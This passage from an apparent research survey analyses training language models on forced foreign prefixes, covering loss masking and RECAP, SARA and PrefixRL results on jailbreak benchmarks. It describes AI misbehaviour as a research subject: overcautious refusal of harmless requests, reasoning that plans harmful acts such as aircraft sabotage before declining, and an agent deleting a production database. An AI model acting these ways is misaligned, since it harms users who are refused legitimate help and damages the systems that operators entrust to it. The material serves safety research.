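where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If training has halved the probability of a forced token, the weight is +*β*, which pushes the probability back up. The effect is small when *β* is 0.001, the value in Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, but it acts on every forced token. They apply the mask to the KL penalty as well as to the main objective, and a trainer who masks only the main objective would keep this pull towards the old behaviour.

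### An ablation with retrieved text

Jin and colleagues also ran the clearest experiment on the mask, although the forced text wasn't dangerous. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, a program inserts passages from Wikipedia, and the model continues. In the main version, the loss covers only the tokens the model generated. They then trained the same models with PPO without the mask and compared the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets.

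| Model | Retrieved text masked | No mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 26.2% |

The 7B model did better with the mask on all seven sets, and the 3B model on five.

The effect is likely to be smaller for dangerous prefixes in GRPO. The retrieved passages appeared mid-episode and depended on the model's queries, so different rollouts contained different passages and their gradients couldn't cancel. There was also a lot of retrieved text, with retrieved content and responses each limited to 500 tokens. In addition, PPO doesn't compare rollouts within a group. It trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward, and with the settings in these experiments a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus that prediction. Suppose this network predicts a reward of 0.3 after a dangerous prefix, but the policy recovers 80% of the time.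 Unmasked tokens near the end of the prefix would then get an average advantage of +0.5, even if every rollout shared them.

Other search agents follow the same practice. *MaskSearch* (2025) masks retrieved tokens in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence the model writes after reading them, because the model sampled those words itself.

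It is less clear whether to mask text that a program inserts in the model's voice. When a model in *Search-R1* produces neither a valid query nor an answer, the program adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The paper defines the mask only for generated and retrieved tokens, which leaves open whether this sentence is masked. By the derivation above, it should be. If the trainer leaves it unmasked, the policy may learn to write such admissions itself. That could be useful, but the policy would not have learned from the reward when to write them.

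A direct test of the mask in recovery training would compare two policies trained on the same dangerous prefixes, one with the mask and one without. It would measure how likely each policy is to write those prefixes, how often it gets into danger in ordinary episodes, and how much better it recovers from text it didn't write than from its own. The mask should mainly affect the first two measures.

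### Why the authorship cue survives

When a language model generates a token, it attends to what it computed at every earlier position. Masking removes the loss on the forced tokens, but the policy can still attend to them, as it must to recover from a forced command. The gradient from the generated tokens also flows back through the computations at the forced positions, so training can change how the policy processes foreign text even though that text contributes no loss.

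A small model of the decision to stop shows the consequence. Let *f* be 1 if the prefix is foreign and *d* be 1 if it is dangerous, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy stops with probability *p*, where:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + w_f f + w_d d$$

If stopping earns a reward of 1 after a dangerous prefix, the gradients of the expected reward are:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_f} = p(1-p)\,f, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial w_d} = p(1-p)\,d$$

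In training, every forced prefix is both dangerous and written in a style unlike the policy's own, so the policy learns to give these two features equal weight when deciding whether to stop. It makes that decision in tokens it generates itself, so masking the loss on the forced tokens doesn't change the gradient on either weight.

Suppose both weights start at zero and ordinary episodes hold *c* at −2.2, a 10% chance of stopping. Once the policy has learned to stop after 95% of the dangerous foreign prefixes, each weight is about 2.57. After a dangerous prefix that it wrote itself, only *w*<sub>d</sub> applies, and it stops 59% of the time. If the foreign wording gives a signal three times as strong as the danger (*f* = 3), it stops only 16% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but a perfect mask would not change them. The trainer has to change which prefixes the policy sees to separate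 the two cues, as the four-cell analysis indicated.

### When outside text is worth learning

Some methods deliberately train on outside tokens because those tokens are part of a good solution. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), each group contains seven of the policy's own attempts at a mathematics problem and one complete solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. When the policy's attempts fail, the outside solution has a high advantage and the policy learns to imitate it.

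The usual ratio for outside text divides the policy's probability for each token, *π*, by the source's probability for it. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1 to avoid computing it, so the ratio became *π*. The gradient on a token's logit was then proportional to *π*(1 − *π*), which is only 0.0099 for a token with a 1% chance under the policy. Training therefore mostly reinforced outside tokens that were already likely under the policy, and the policy's outputs quickly became less varied. To correct this, they replaced *π* with *π*/(*π* + 0.1). This raises the factor for the 1% token to about 0.082 and lowers it for a 50% token from 0.25 to 0.069.

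Huang and colleagues instead replace one ordinary rollout in each group with one that starts from part of a DeepSeek-R1 solution. The policy writes the rest, and the whole rollout's advantage applies to the prefix. They use the policy's own earlier probability in the ratio, so for an advantage of 1 the initial push on the 1% token is 0.99, a hundred times the 0.0099 above. To keep such tokens from dominating the update, they train only on the prefix tokens where the policy is most uncertain about what comes next.

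Masking the prefix seems to matter. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 45.5 on a set of math tests. Adding a plain supervised loss on the outside solutions lowered the average to 40.1, while the prefix method raised it to 51.8. These comparisons change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of masking. They do show that outside tokens can help or harm a policy depending on how the trainer weights them.

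Both methods would be dangerous if used unchanged in recovery training. The reward applies to the whole rollout, so a successful recovery would reinforce the command that made it necessary. The reweighting by Yan and colleagues would also give the largest updates to tokens with a probability of about 8%, the sort of unfamiliar tokens found in wording that differs from the policy's own.

### No direct lesson against the first mistake

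The masked objective contains no term for the probability of the prefix, so it doesn't directly train the policy to avoid the dangerous step. The probability of that step can still change through shared parameters, as the unprefixed solutions did in the experiments by Setlur and colleagues, but the objective doesn't guarantee that the probability will fall.

Masking doesn't teach the policy to avoid the harmful actions in a prefix. A trainer could try to teach this by giving the forced tokens a negative weight, but the policy would also learn to avoid the harmless actions that make up much of a typical prefix, such as the commands that list the largest directories. If the prefix came from another writer, the policy would also learn to avoid that writer's phrasing, which it seldom uses anyway.

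*It Takes 8 Tokens* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could target the dangerous step more precisely. The policy, Qwen3-4B, writes the first 50 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. The trainer then collects eight continuations of 8 tokens each, two from the policy and six from Gemma 3 4B, which is weaker at mathematics. The policy completes the solution from each branch, and the branch's reward is the average reward of its completions. The update covers only the 8 branch tokens and leaves out the opening and the completions, so the mask is nearly the reverse of the one in recovery training.

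The trained model solved 64.2% of the test problems, compared with 62.3% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of samples. When all eight branches came from the policy itself, the figure was 61.9%. The ablations vary each branch's source and weight, but not which tokens the update covers.

In the running example, the branches would be different commands that the agent might write after listing the directories. Deleting the database would lead to lower rewards than checking its contents, so training would make the deletion less likely. However, the policy would not learn to recover, because it isn't trained on the completions. If the policy already recovered well, for example by always catching the command before it ran, the deletion branch would earn full reward and training would no longer discourage it, unless the trainer also penalised writing the command.

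## Does recovery learned from foreign prefixes carry over to ordinary use?

With the loss masked on the forced prefix, a policy learns only from what it writes afterward. Ordinary use has no such prefix, so the obvious check is to test the trained policy without one. Researchers have done this with chat models given harmful requests and with models solving mathematics problems. In both cases much of the training carried over, but these tests don't isolate cases where the policy's own output created the problem it must recover from.

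### Refusals at the start of a reply

The idea of training a model to recover from a forced harmful opening comes from work on chat models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions without safety training on harmful answers. The two versions differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens. Safety training had mainly taught the models to open with a refusal. Once a reply opens that way, even a model without safety training will usually go on refusing, because text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. If the reply opens with compliance instead, safety training gives much less protection.

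The usual training stages give a model almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't begin one and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the reward can't correct what would follow one. The same rarity leads trainers to use forced prefixes for agents. The proposed remedy was to train on "safety recovery examples", in which a refusal follows the first part of a harmful answer.

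*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training concentrates on early tokens because a refusal becomes predictable once it has begun, which leaves little to learn from its later tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations at various depths in a reply, after inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. A safety-trained model's activations may therefore reflect the harm in a long prefix even while the model continues the text. Recovery training could strengthen the link between that signal and stopping without relying on foreign wording.

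### Training on reasoning that has gone wrong

Peng and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They first tested how models without recovery training respond to foreign reasoning, using models "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, or trained to reason from its outputs. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version answered 72.2% of 313 harmful requests safely, but only 35.1% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of the 1.5-billion version's reasoning. Good reasoning had the opposite effect, with an opening by the 32-billion version raising an 8-billion Llama model's share of safe answers from 57.8% to 71.2%.

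These models mostly followed foreign text in whichever direction it led, so they began recovery training without a strong habit of overriding it. Such a habit would have made them most likely to learn the authorship cue as a shortcut.

RECAP trains a policy partly on prompts followed by misleading reasoning from another model. The main training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. About half of the harmful and harmless prompts came with a 500-word reasoning prefix. For each harmful prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with weak safety training wrote five pieces of reasoning, and a safety classifier helped pick an unsafe one. For the harmless prompts, the researchers trained a copy of this model to be overcautious and used its reasoning in favour of refusing. The mathematics problems had no prefixes. The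 policy wrote 16 continuations per prompt, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

The baseline was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same prompts without prefixes. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The last row shows how often the policy helped with harmless requests, and the other rows show how often its answers were safe.

| Test | Foreign prefix in test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
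|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | No | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests with unsafe reasoning | Yes | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak | No | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress | No | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | No | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

RECAP improved on DAPO by about 16 and 18 percentage points on WildJailbreak and Fortress, which contain jailbreak prompts that disguise a harmful request, even though DAPO had trained on roughly twice as many harmful prompts without prefixes. A policy that had only learned to react to foreign text would have gained nothing on these tests. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy showed a similar gain on WildJailbreak, from 77.6% to 91.7%. The result also doesn't depend on an automated judge, since human raters who read 250 answers rated 92.8% of RECAP's as safe and 82.0% of DAPO's.

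RECAP was nearly perfect on prefixed requests within a few hundred updates, but its benefit took longer to appear without a prefix. On unprefixed jailbreaks, DAPO was ahead at first, then levelled off while RECAP kept improving.

RECAP's gains also persisted in harder tests. When foreign text replaced the policy's entire reasoning, leaving it to write only the answer, the Llama policy trained with RECAP still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% for DAPO. When the flawed reasoning was inserted again after the policy had rejected it, RECAP's score fell only to 97.4% by the third round, and DAPO's fell to 69.7%. On five sets of jailbreak prompts that differed from the training prompts and had no inserted reasoning, RECAP scored between 78.9% and 88.1%, and DAPO between 51.9% and 71.0%.

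### Prefixes from another family

A policy trained with prefixes from one model family might learn to react to that family's habits. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy twice, once with prefixes from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and once with prefixes from Llama 3.2 1B. Both policies answered 99.7% of prefixed requests safely. On WildJailbreak, the policy trained with Qwen prefixes scored 90.7% and the one trained with Llama prefixes scored 89.9%, compared with 80.7% for DAPO.

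The test prefixes came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the policy trained on Llama prefixes had learned something that worked across model families. It could still have learned to react to any text unlike its own. If so, training on prefixes less like the policy's own text should carry over less well to unprefixed prompts, and the two WildJailbreak scores show no sign of this. But the comparison is weak because Peng and colleagues don't report how improbable either set of prefixes was under the policy. In the main experiment, the prefixes may have differed only mildly from the policy's own text, since the Llama policy and the model that wrote its prefixes had both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

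### When every harmful prompt had a prefix

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts that came with a prefix. They used the Llama policy, left out the mathematics problems, and gave no prefixes to the harmless prompts.

| Harmful prompts with a prefix | Safe with a prefix | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DAPO) | 87.5% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% |
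| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |

The last row reproduces the confounded training set described earlier, in which every harmful prompt came with foreign text and no harmless prompt did. A policy could have earned full reward by refusing whenever it saw foreign text and helping otherwise. Such a policy would have stayed near the untrained model's 24.4% on WildJailbreak, where there is no foreign text. The trained policy scored 80.4%. Peng and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it is the best evidence in their paper against a pure authorship rule.

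The user's request was itself harmful here, so the policy could learn to recognise the harm from the request, whatever the inserted reasoning looked like. An agent often can't do this. In the database example, the request to free disk space is harmless, and all the evidence of danger is in the agent's own record.

Raising the share of training examples with flawed prefixes from 75% to 100% gave some evidence against carry-over. The score with a prefix rose slightly, but the WildJailbreak score fell by 5.4 points and the Fortress score by 2.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that a policy that always starts from flawed reasoning practises only recovery and doesn't learn to begin reasoning safely. The scores would also drop if recovery depended partly on the foreign text, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

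Chance may also explain part of the drop. In another of their experiments, a run without prefixes scored 63.4% on WildJailbreak, 5.8 points below the DAPO run in the table. The two runs may have used different training prompts, but the gap shows that details unrelated to the share of prefixes can shift the score by a few points.

At 25%, the policy had already made about three-quarters of the total gain on prefixed requests, but its scores on the two jailbreak tests had hardly changed. Anyone who tested only with foreign prefixes would have concluded that the training was working well. The paper's text says that every prefixed model did better than DAPO on jailbreaks, but the WildJailbreak figure contradicts this.

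Lengthening the prefix from 100 to 500 words raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.9% to 83.7%. At 700 words it fell to 80.6%, although the Fortress score rose from 83.0% to 86.5%. Helpfulness on harmless requests also fell at 700 words, so the policy may have become somewhat too ready to refuse.

### Overturning whatever the trainer inserted

In the main experiment, the inserted reasoning was always wrong, favouring compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The policy could therefore earn full reward on prefixed prompts by reversing the inserted text's conclusion, without judging the request. This is an inference from the design, and Peng and colleagues don't discuss it. The table compares such a policy with one that judges every request on its merits. Without inserted text, both policies judge the request.

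| Request | Inserted reasoning | In training? | Right answer | Judges the request | Reverses inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | In favour of complying | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless | In favour of refusing | Yes | Help | Help | Help |
| Harmful | In favour of refusing | No | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
| Harmless | In favour of helping | No | Help | Help | Refuse |

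The four-cell analysis called for safe foreign prefixes that the policy should continue. In the harmless prefixed prompts, the policy also had to overturn the prefix, so foreign text still predicted that a change of course would be rewarded. RECAP's good results on harmless requests don't rule out the reversing policy either, because those tests had no inserted text.

The last two rows would settle the question. A tester could insert correct reasoning from another model and count how often the trained policy abandons it. Peng and colleagues ran this test on models that had not been trained with RECAP, and those models followed the correct reasoning, but they report no result for policies trained with RECAP.

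The gains on unprefixed jailbreaks show that the policy didn't learn only to reverse inserted text. It may have learned both to judge requests better and to reverse inserted text. An agent that learned both would score well on recovery but also tend to abandon sound work begun by others, such as another agent's repair.

Training on correct reasoning doesn't solve this on its own. When Peng and colleagues started the policy's reasoning about harmful prompts with a safe prefix during training, it scored 33.9% on WildJailbreak, compared with 63.4% when trained without prefixes and 89.5% with unsafe ones. The safe prefix already contained the right decision, so the policy could earn the reward by following it. The experiment didn't include a mixture of right and wrong prefixes, which would force the policy to tell them apart.

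### Did the policy recover or avoid the danger?

A policy can answer an unprefixed jailbreak safely without any recovery, because it may recognise the request at once and never begin to plan anything harmful. The share of unsafe answers therefore depends both on how often the policy starts reasoning towards harm and on how often it then recovers.

On WildJailbreak, 27.1% of DAPO's answers and 11.3% of RECAP's were unsafe. If DAPO's policy began harmful reasoning on 40% of the prompts, it must have recovered from 32% of those starts. RECAP's lower figure could mean that its policy began harmful reasoning just as often but recovered 72% of the time, or that it recovered at the same rate as DAPO's but began harmful reasoning on only 17% of the prompts. Either would be an improvement, but only the increase in recovery would show that training on foreign prefixes had taught the policy to correct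 its own reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that recovery learned from foreign prefixes carries over to ordinary use. Without any inserted text, RECAP's policy reflected on its own reasoning in 74.2% of WildJailbreak examples, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. In one Fortress example, the prompt used unusual characters to hide a request for a firearm part. Both policies decoded the request, but DAPO's continued towards complying, while RECAP's wrote that supplying the designs could be illegal and changed course. In that example, RECAP's policy recovered from text it had written itself, but the reflection rates also include cases where no harmful reasoning had begun.

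Peng and colleagues also looked at where the policy first reflected after a foreign prefix. This happened in the first quarter of the policy's own reasoning in 31.1% of cases, the second quarter in 32.1%, the third in 24.8%, and the last in 12.0%. They take this as evidence that the policy wasn't merely detecting the end of the inserted text. The spread does count against an immediate reaction at the boundary, but the foreign text stays in the context and can also influence the policy later. The reasoning after the prefix was also short, averaging about 200 tokens for the 14-billion-parameter policy, so the second quarter begins only about 50 tokens in.

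### A case where prefixes lowered ordinary results

A later paper reports a less favourable outcome. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, studied replies whose reasoning and final answer conflict, for instance when a model plans how to carry out a harmful request and then declines to help. Their method, SARA, rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. For a harmful prompt the reward is:

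$$R = \tfrac12 R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac12 R_{\text{answer}}$$

*R*<sub>reasoning</sub> and *R*<sub>answer</sub> are safety scores between 0 and 1. *N* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the number before the first "safety-aware" sentence, where the model recognises the harm and uses this to refuse, stop or redirect. If 5 of 20 sentences come before the first safety-aware one, the factor in brackets is 0.75. If no sentence is safety-aware, the factor is zero.

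The researchers trained two distilled Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using both SARA and their own version of RECAP. They ran each method both with prefixes on half of the prompts and with no prefixes. The table shows how often the reasoning contained a safety-aware sentence and how often the final answer was safe.

| Model and method | Prefixes in training | Aware, prefixed test | Safe answer, prefixed test | Aware, ordinary test | Safe answer, ordinary test |
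|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RECAP | No | 51.8% | 99.8% | 75.2% | 99.2% |
| 8B, RECAP | Yes | 57.8% | 99.4% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| 8B, SARA | No | 62.9% | 92.1% | 89.0% | 97.8% |
| 8B, SARA | Yes | 75.1% | 97.4% | 72.8% | 95.4% |
| 14B, RECAP | No | 53.7% | 92.7% | 81.6% | 96.6% |
| 14B, RECAP | Yes | 70.9% | 99.0% | 75.8% | 96.6% |
| 14B, SARA | No | 76.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 95.2% |
| 14B, SARA | Yes | 77.0% | 95.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

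Training with prefixes made the reasoning more safety-aware in all four prefixed tests and less safety-aware in all four ordinary tests. The smallest drop in the ordinary tests, 4.2 points, could be chance in a test of 500 prompts, but SARA's drops of 16.2 and 9.8 points are too large to be chance. The safety of the final answers in the ordinary tests never improved, and it fell by at most 2.4 points.

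The loss may simply reflect less practice at starting the reasoning, since putting prefixes on half of the prompts left only about 500 harmful ones on which the policy had to do this itself. This would also explain why SARA lost more than RECAP, because SARA directly rewards early awareness and so benefits more from prompts without prefixes.

A partial authorship shortcut would also fit the results, and the design made one easy to learn. Every prefix for a harmful prompt began with the same fixed sentence, followed by 100 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers made the test prefixes the same way. The policy could have learned to treat the fixed sentence as a signal to start thinking about safety. It didn't depend entirely on that signal, because the SARA policies trained with prefixes were still more safety-aware on ordinary prompts than the original models (72.8%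 against 56.6% for the smaller model, and 80.4% against 33.8% for the larger).

Two changes to the experiment could separate these explanations. The first is to keep all 1,000 harmful prompts without prefixes and add the prefixed ones to them, so that a shortage of ordinary practice could no longer cause a drop. The second is to remove or reword the fixed sentence in the test prefixes. If safety awareness then fell towards its level without prefix training, that would show the policy had learned to use the sentence as a cue.

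Zhou and colleagues' results don't flatly contradict those of Peng and colleagues. Their policies trained without prefixes already answered ordinary prompts safely at least 94% of the time, which left little room for improvement, while the jailbreak prompts used by Peng and colleagues left a lot. Zhou and colleagues also used much shorter prefixes, and Peng and colleagues had found that recovery learned from short prefixes carried over less. Finally, Zhou and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights rather than the whole model, and sampled 4 continuations per prompt instead of 16.

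### Back-generalisation in mathematics

The strongest evidence that training on prefixed problems can change unprefixed behaviour comes from mathematics. Setlur and colleagues found that training only on problems with a prefix improved performance on the same problems without one, an effect they call back-generalisation. Their method, PrefixRL, normally trains on both kinds of problem, but they left out the unprefixed ones to isolate this effect.

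The training prefixes in these experiments came from a fixed band of lengths, and the policy was then tested on every length down to zero. Performance improved first near the lengths used in training, then on shorter prefixes, and finally on problems with no prefix. Using only very long training prefixes slowed the transfer, but gains on unprefixed problems were still measurable after 800 steps, so training on the late parts of solutions had also changed how the policy began them.

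Another experiment tested what the prefix and the task need to have in common. The researchers put one hard problem and its full solution in the context and trained the policy to solve a different problem. When the same strategy solved both, the trained policy solved the target problem within four attempts 63% of the time and the problem in the context 60% of the time. With ordinary training on the target problem alone, the policy reached 18%. When the two problems were unrelated, the extra context made little difference.

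This suggests that transfer from recovery training depends on whether the policy treats a danger described in a foreign style as related to the same danger described in its own words. Recovery should then transfer better from a prefix that closely resembles the policy's usual work than from one with an implausible plot, even if both end in the same command.

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained on three prefixed versions of each problem and the original. Each prefix covered 40% to 80% of a correct solution. A Llama policy improved about as much with prefixes from Qwen3-4B as with its own, both on the training problems and on a held-out competition test. The reverse pairing also worked. Since a quarter of the training problems had no prefix, these results don't show that training on foreign prefixes alone would carry over equally well.

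Correct prefixes helped in mathematics, but prefixes of safe reasoning helped little in Peng and colleagues' work. The difference is probably how much the prefix left for the policy to do. A partial solution brings the policy to a promising point without giving it the answer, but if the prefix already contains the decision to refuse, the policy has almost nothing left to learn. The prefix for an agent should therefore end before the decision the trainer wants to teach. In the database example, it shouldn't include the sentence in which the agent realises its mistake.

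### A less noisy gradient

Setlur and colleagues also measured gradients during training for PrefixRL, ordinary reinforcement learning, and a method that trains directly on correct outside solutions when all the policy's own attempts fail. PrefixRL had the largest average gradient and the lowest variance of the three.

One reason is that more groups contain both successes and failures. If a policy solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If a prefix raises the success rate to 30%, the chance of a mixed group is about 94%. Because part of each prefixed solution was already in place, PrefixRL also sampled fewer than half as many tokens per batch, which reduced the variance further.

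Training directly on outside solutions weights each token by the probability ratio described earlier, which could be as small as 0.001 for unlikely tokens. In these experiments the gradients were noisy, and at one point their size jumped sharply, a sign of unstable training. PrefixRL masks the prefix, so it doesn't need these weights.

A dangerous prefix should bring the same benefit, a cleaner gradient, as long as the policy recovers in some rollouts and not in others. But a cleaner gradient doesn't help the policy separate danger from foreign wording. If the two always occur together in training, the policy also learns any dependence on the wording faster.

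### A guarantee that covers only correct prefixes

Setlur and colleagues prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change what the best policy is. Let *J*(*π*) be the total reward of policy *π* on ordinary problems and *J*<sub>pre</sub>(*π*) its total reward on prefixed ones. PrefixRL looks for the policy that achieves:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\bigl[J_{\text{pre}}(\pi)+J(\pi)\bigr]$$

The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that the model can represent a policy *μ* that writes exactly those solutions with probability 1. This policy solves every problem with or without a prefix, so it maximises both terms at once. The largest possible sum is therefore the sum of the two separate maxima, and any policy that reaches it must also maximise *J*, as the trainer wanted.

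A dangerous prefix breaks the assumption, because an ideal agent would never write the command that deletes the production database. The argument can be repaired by assuming that a single policy could do as well as possible both in ordinary episodes and after dangerous prefixes, and a large model can probably represent such a policy. But the conclusion would still apply only to a policy that maximises the reward exactly, and the two-cue rule in the earlier example fell only 0.000085 short of the danger rule in ordinary episodes.

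### From chat replies to agents

RECAP, SARA and PrefixRL were tested on single replies. None of the experiments put an agent in the same dangerous situation twice, once through text it didn't write and once through its own, and Zhou and colleagues list tool use among the settings their work doesn't cover. The results support some transfer from foreign prefixes to ordinary prompts, but they can't show how much an agent's recovery differs between foreign prefixes and its own.

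An agent also has less time to recover. Safety scores for chat models usually depend on the final answer. In the prefixed test by Zhou and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with RECAP gave a safe answer 99.4% of the time, but its reasoning contained a safety-aware sentence only 57.8% of the time. In one example, it kept considering ways to sabotage an aircraft's navigation system before declining to help. A chat model does no damage with a plan it drops before answering, but an agent may run several commands before it writes a final message. If one of those commands deletes data, a refusal in the final message would come too late to prevent it.

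## Does it help to have the policy write the prefix itself?

Training on prefixes the policy didn't write gives it no practice at recovering from dangerous text in its own style. A trainer can add that practice by having the policy write the dangerous prefix. The policy seldom writes one unprompted, so the trainer has to elicit it, and most ways of doing so leave traces in the text.

### Rewording a foreign prefix

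One method has the policy reword a foreign prefix that already contains the mistake. In the database example, the trainer shows the policy the first step of the foreign agent's reasoning, asks for the same step in the policy's own words, and replaces the original with the new version. The trainer repeats this for each step, through the sentence that calls the directory old test data. If the policy changes a command, the trainer runs the new command on a copy of the machine and records the real output. The prefix still ends with the command to delete the database.

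Researchers developed this kind of rewording for supervised training, where training on text unlike a model's own outputs can make it lose other skills. The template in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) prompts the model to write its own response with a reference answer as a guide. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a procedure that samples several unaided answers and keeps a correct one. If none is correct, the model rewords the expert's solution, and the procedure adds the expert's own text to the training set only if the reworded versions are also wrong. For recovery training, the trainer would instead keep the versions that preserve the mistake.

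A reworded prefix keeps the plan of the original. If the foreign agent lists every directory before opening any, and the policy would normally open the largest one at once, the order of the steps is still foreign after rewording. The instruction to reword can also affect the style. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out that a model may write differently when told to rewrite than when it answers a question, and that fixed templates can reduce variety. They use reinforcement learning to train a small add-on to the model that does the rewriting.

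### Asking the policy to make the mistake

The policy can also write the prefix without starting from another model's text. The trainer shows it several of its own ordinary episodes and asks it to write another in which the agent mistakes the production database for test data. As described earlier, Claude models almost stopped reporting insertions when the inserted text imitated their own samples in this way. Wang and colleagues used the same five samples for every insertion of a given type, so the new text could have copied peculiarities of those five. Using different samples for each prefix would reduce that risk.

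A policy that writes such an episode with the ending already decided may plant a hint that an honest mistake would not contain, or invent command output. The trainer can avoid invented output by having the policy run the commands on a copy of the server. For example, the trainer adds an instruction to free space as fast as possible without inspecting directories, lets the policy work until it writes the delete command, and then saves the episode without the instruction. The commands and outputs are now real, but the policy may have written that it is skipping the inspection "as requested", and that request is no longer in the record. It may also have left out checks that it would normally make.

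The trainer can measure these traces. Let *c* be the removed instruction, and compare the log-likelihood of the prefix *y* with and without it. The earlier split between decision and wording applies here too:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid c,x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(d \mid c,x)}{P(d \mid x)}}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(y \mid c,x,d)}{P(y \mid x,d)}}_{\text{wording}}$$

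Suppose the instruction raises the chance of the fatal decision from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The decision term is then the natural logarithm of 5,000, or 8.5 nats, which is the effect the trainer wanted. If the total is 20 nats, the other 11.5 come from traces in the wording. The trainer can use the tokens that contribute most to find which sentences to replace.

Another option is to generate many candidates and favour those whose wording is about as likely without the instruction as with it. This works only if the instruction leaves slight traces in the wording. The number of candidates needed grows roughly as *e* to the power of the average wording term, so an average of 3 nats requires about 20 candidates and an average of 11.5 nats about 100,000.

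If the trainer changes the machine instead of the instructions, no request is missing from the training context. For example, the trainer could give the database directory a misleading name, so that the policy often makes the mistake by itself. The machine must still contain enough evidence for a careful agent to notice the danger. The policy may also learn to distrust that kind of name.

A safety-trained policy may refuse to write a blatantly harmful prefix. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, some models had trouble arguing against even a harmless preference. Gemma 3 27B wrote 667 pieces of reasoning for the option it did not prefer, and only 553 passed a check that they favoured that option, compared with 630 when it argued for the option it preferred. For Claude Opus 4.5, 651 of 652 passed. Refusals also bias the training set, because the prefixes that remain tend to show milder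 dangers. A prefix for the mistaken-directory episode is easier to obtain than one that shows sabotage, because the agent in that episode means no harm.

### Collecting real failures

The most faithful method is to wait for the policy to fail. The trainer runs ordinary episodes on disposable copies of the server, where a program blocks any command that would delete the database. When the program blocks a command, the trainer saves the text and the machine's state, then starts new rollouts from that point.

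If the policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, collecting 1,000 prefixes from its failures would take about 10 million episodes. Setlur and colleagues used repeated sampling to collect correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. Even counting the computation for this sampling, their method reached the same training reward with half the computation of the strongest alternative. The sampling was worthwhile because each prefix could be used in many rollouts, and the same would hold for dangerous prefixes.

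Sampling in stages takes much less compute. Suppose the mistake has three parts: the policy skips the inspection (1 time in 20), then calls the directory test data (1 in 25), and then writes the delete command without asking (1 in 20). All three occur together 1 time in 10,000. If the trainer samples each part until it occurs and then continues from there, the whole prefix takes 20 + 25 + 20 = 65 short samples on average. Macar and colleagues used a one-stage version of this method to get their resampled sentences. The policy writes every word in its ordinary context, but the method overrepresents openings from which the mistake was unlikely to follow. The trainer also has to know the parts in advance.

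If the trainer replays a failure that the policy has just produced, exactly as written, nothing in it suggests a different author. But the failure goes out of date as training changes the policy. The trainer can score old prefixes under the current policy and drop those whose likelihood has fallen too far, or collect new ones. *LLM4Cov* (2026), a study of agents that write tests for hardware designs, takes the second approach, generating training episodes in stages, each based on the current version of the model.

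### Correcting one's own errors

The best-known evidence for training on current errors is *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In that paper, supervised training on a model's saved errors made it better at correcting old attempts but worse at correcting new ones. The paper's own method, SCoRe, has the policy make a first attempt, gives it a standard instruction to look for errors without telling it whether that attempt was right, and rewards the second attempt.

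The programming experiments also include another model's errors. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of problems, then tested it on faulty programs written by PaLM 2 and on its own attempts at a separate set, HumanEval.

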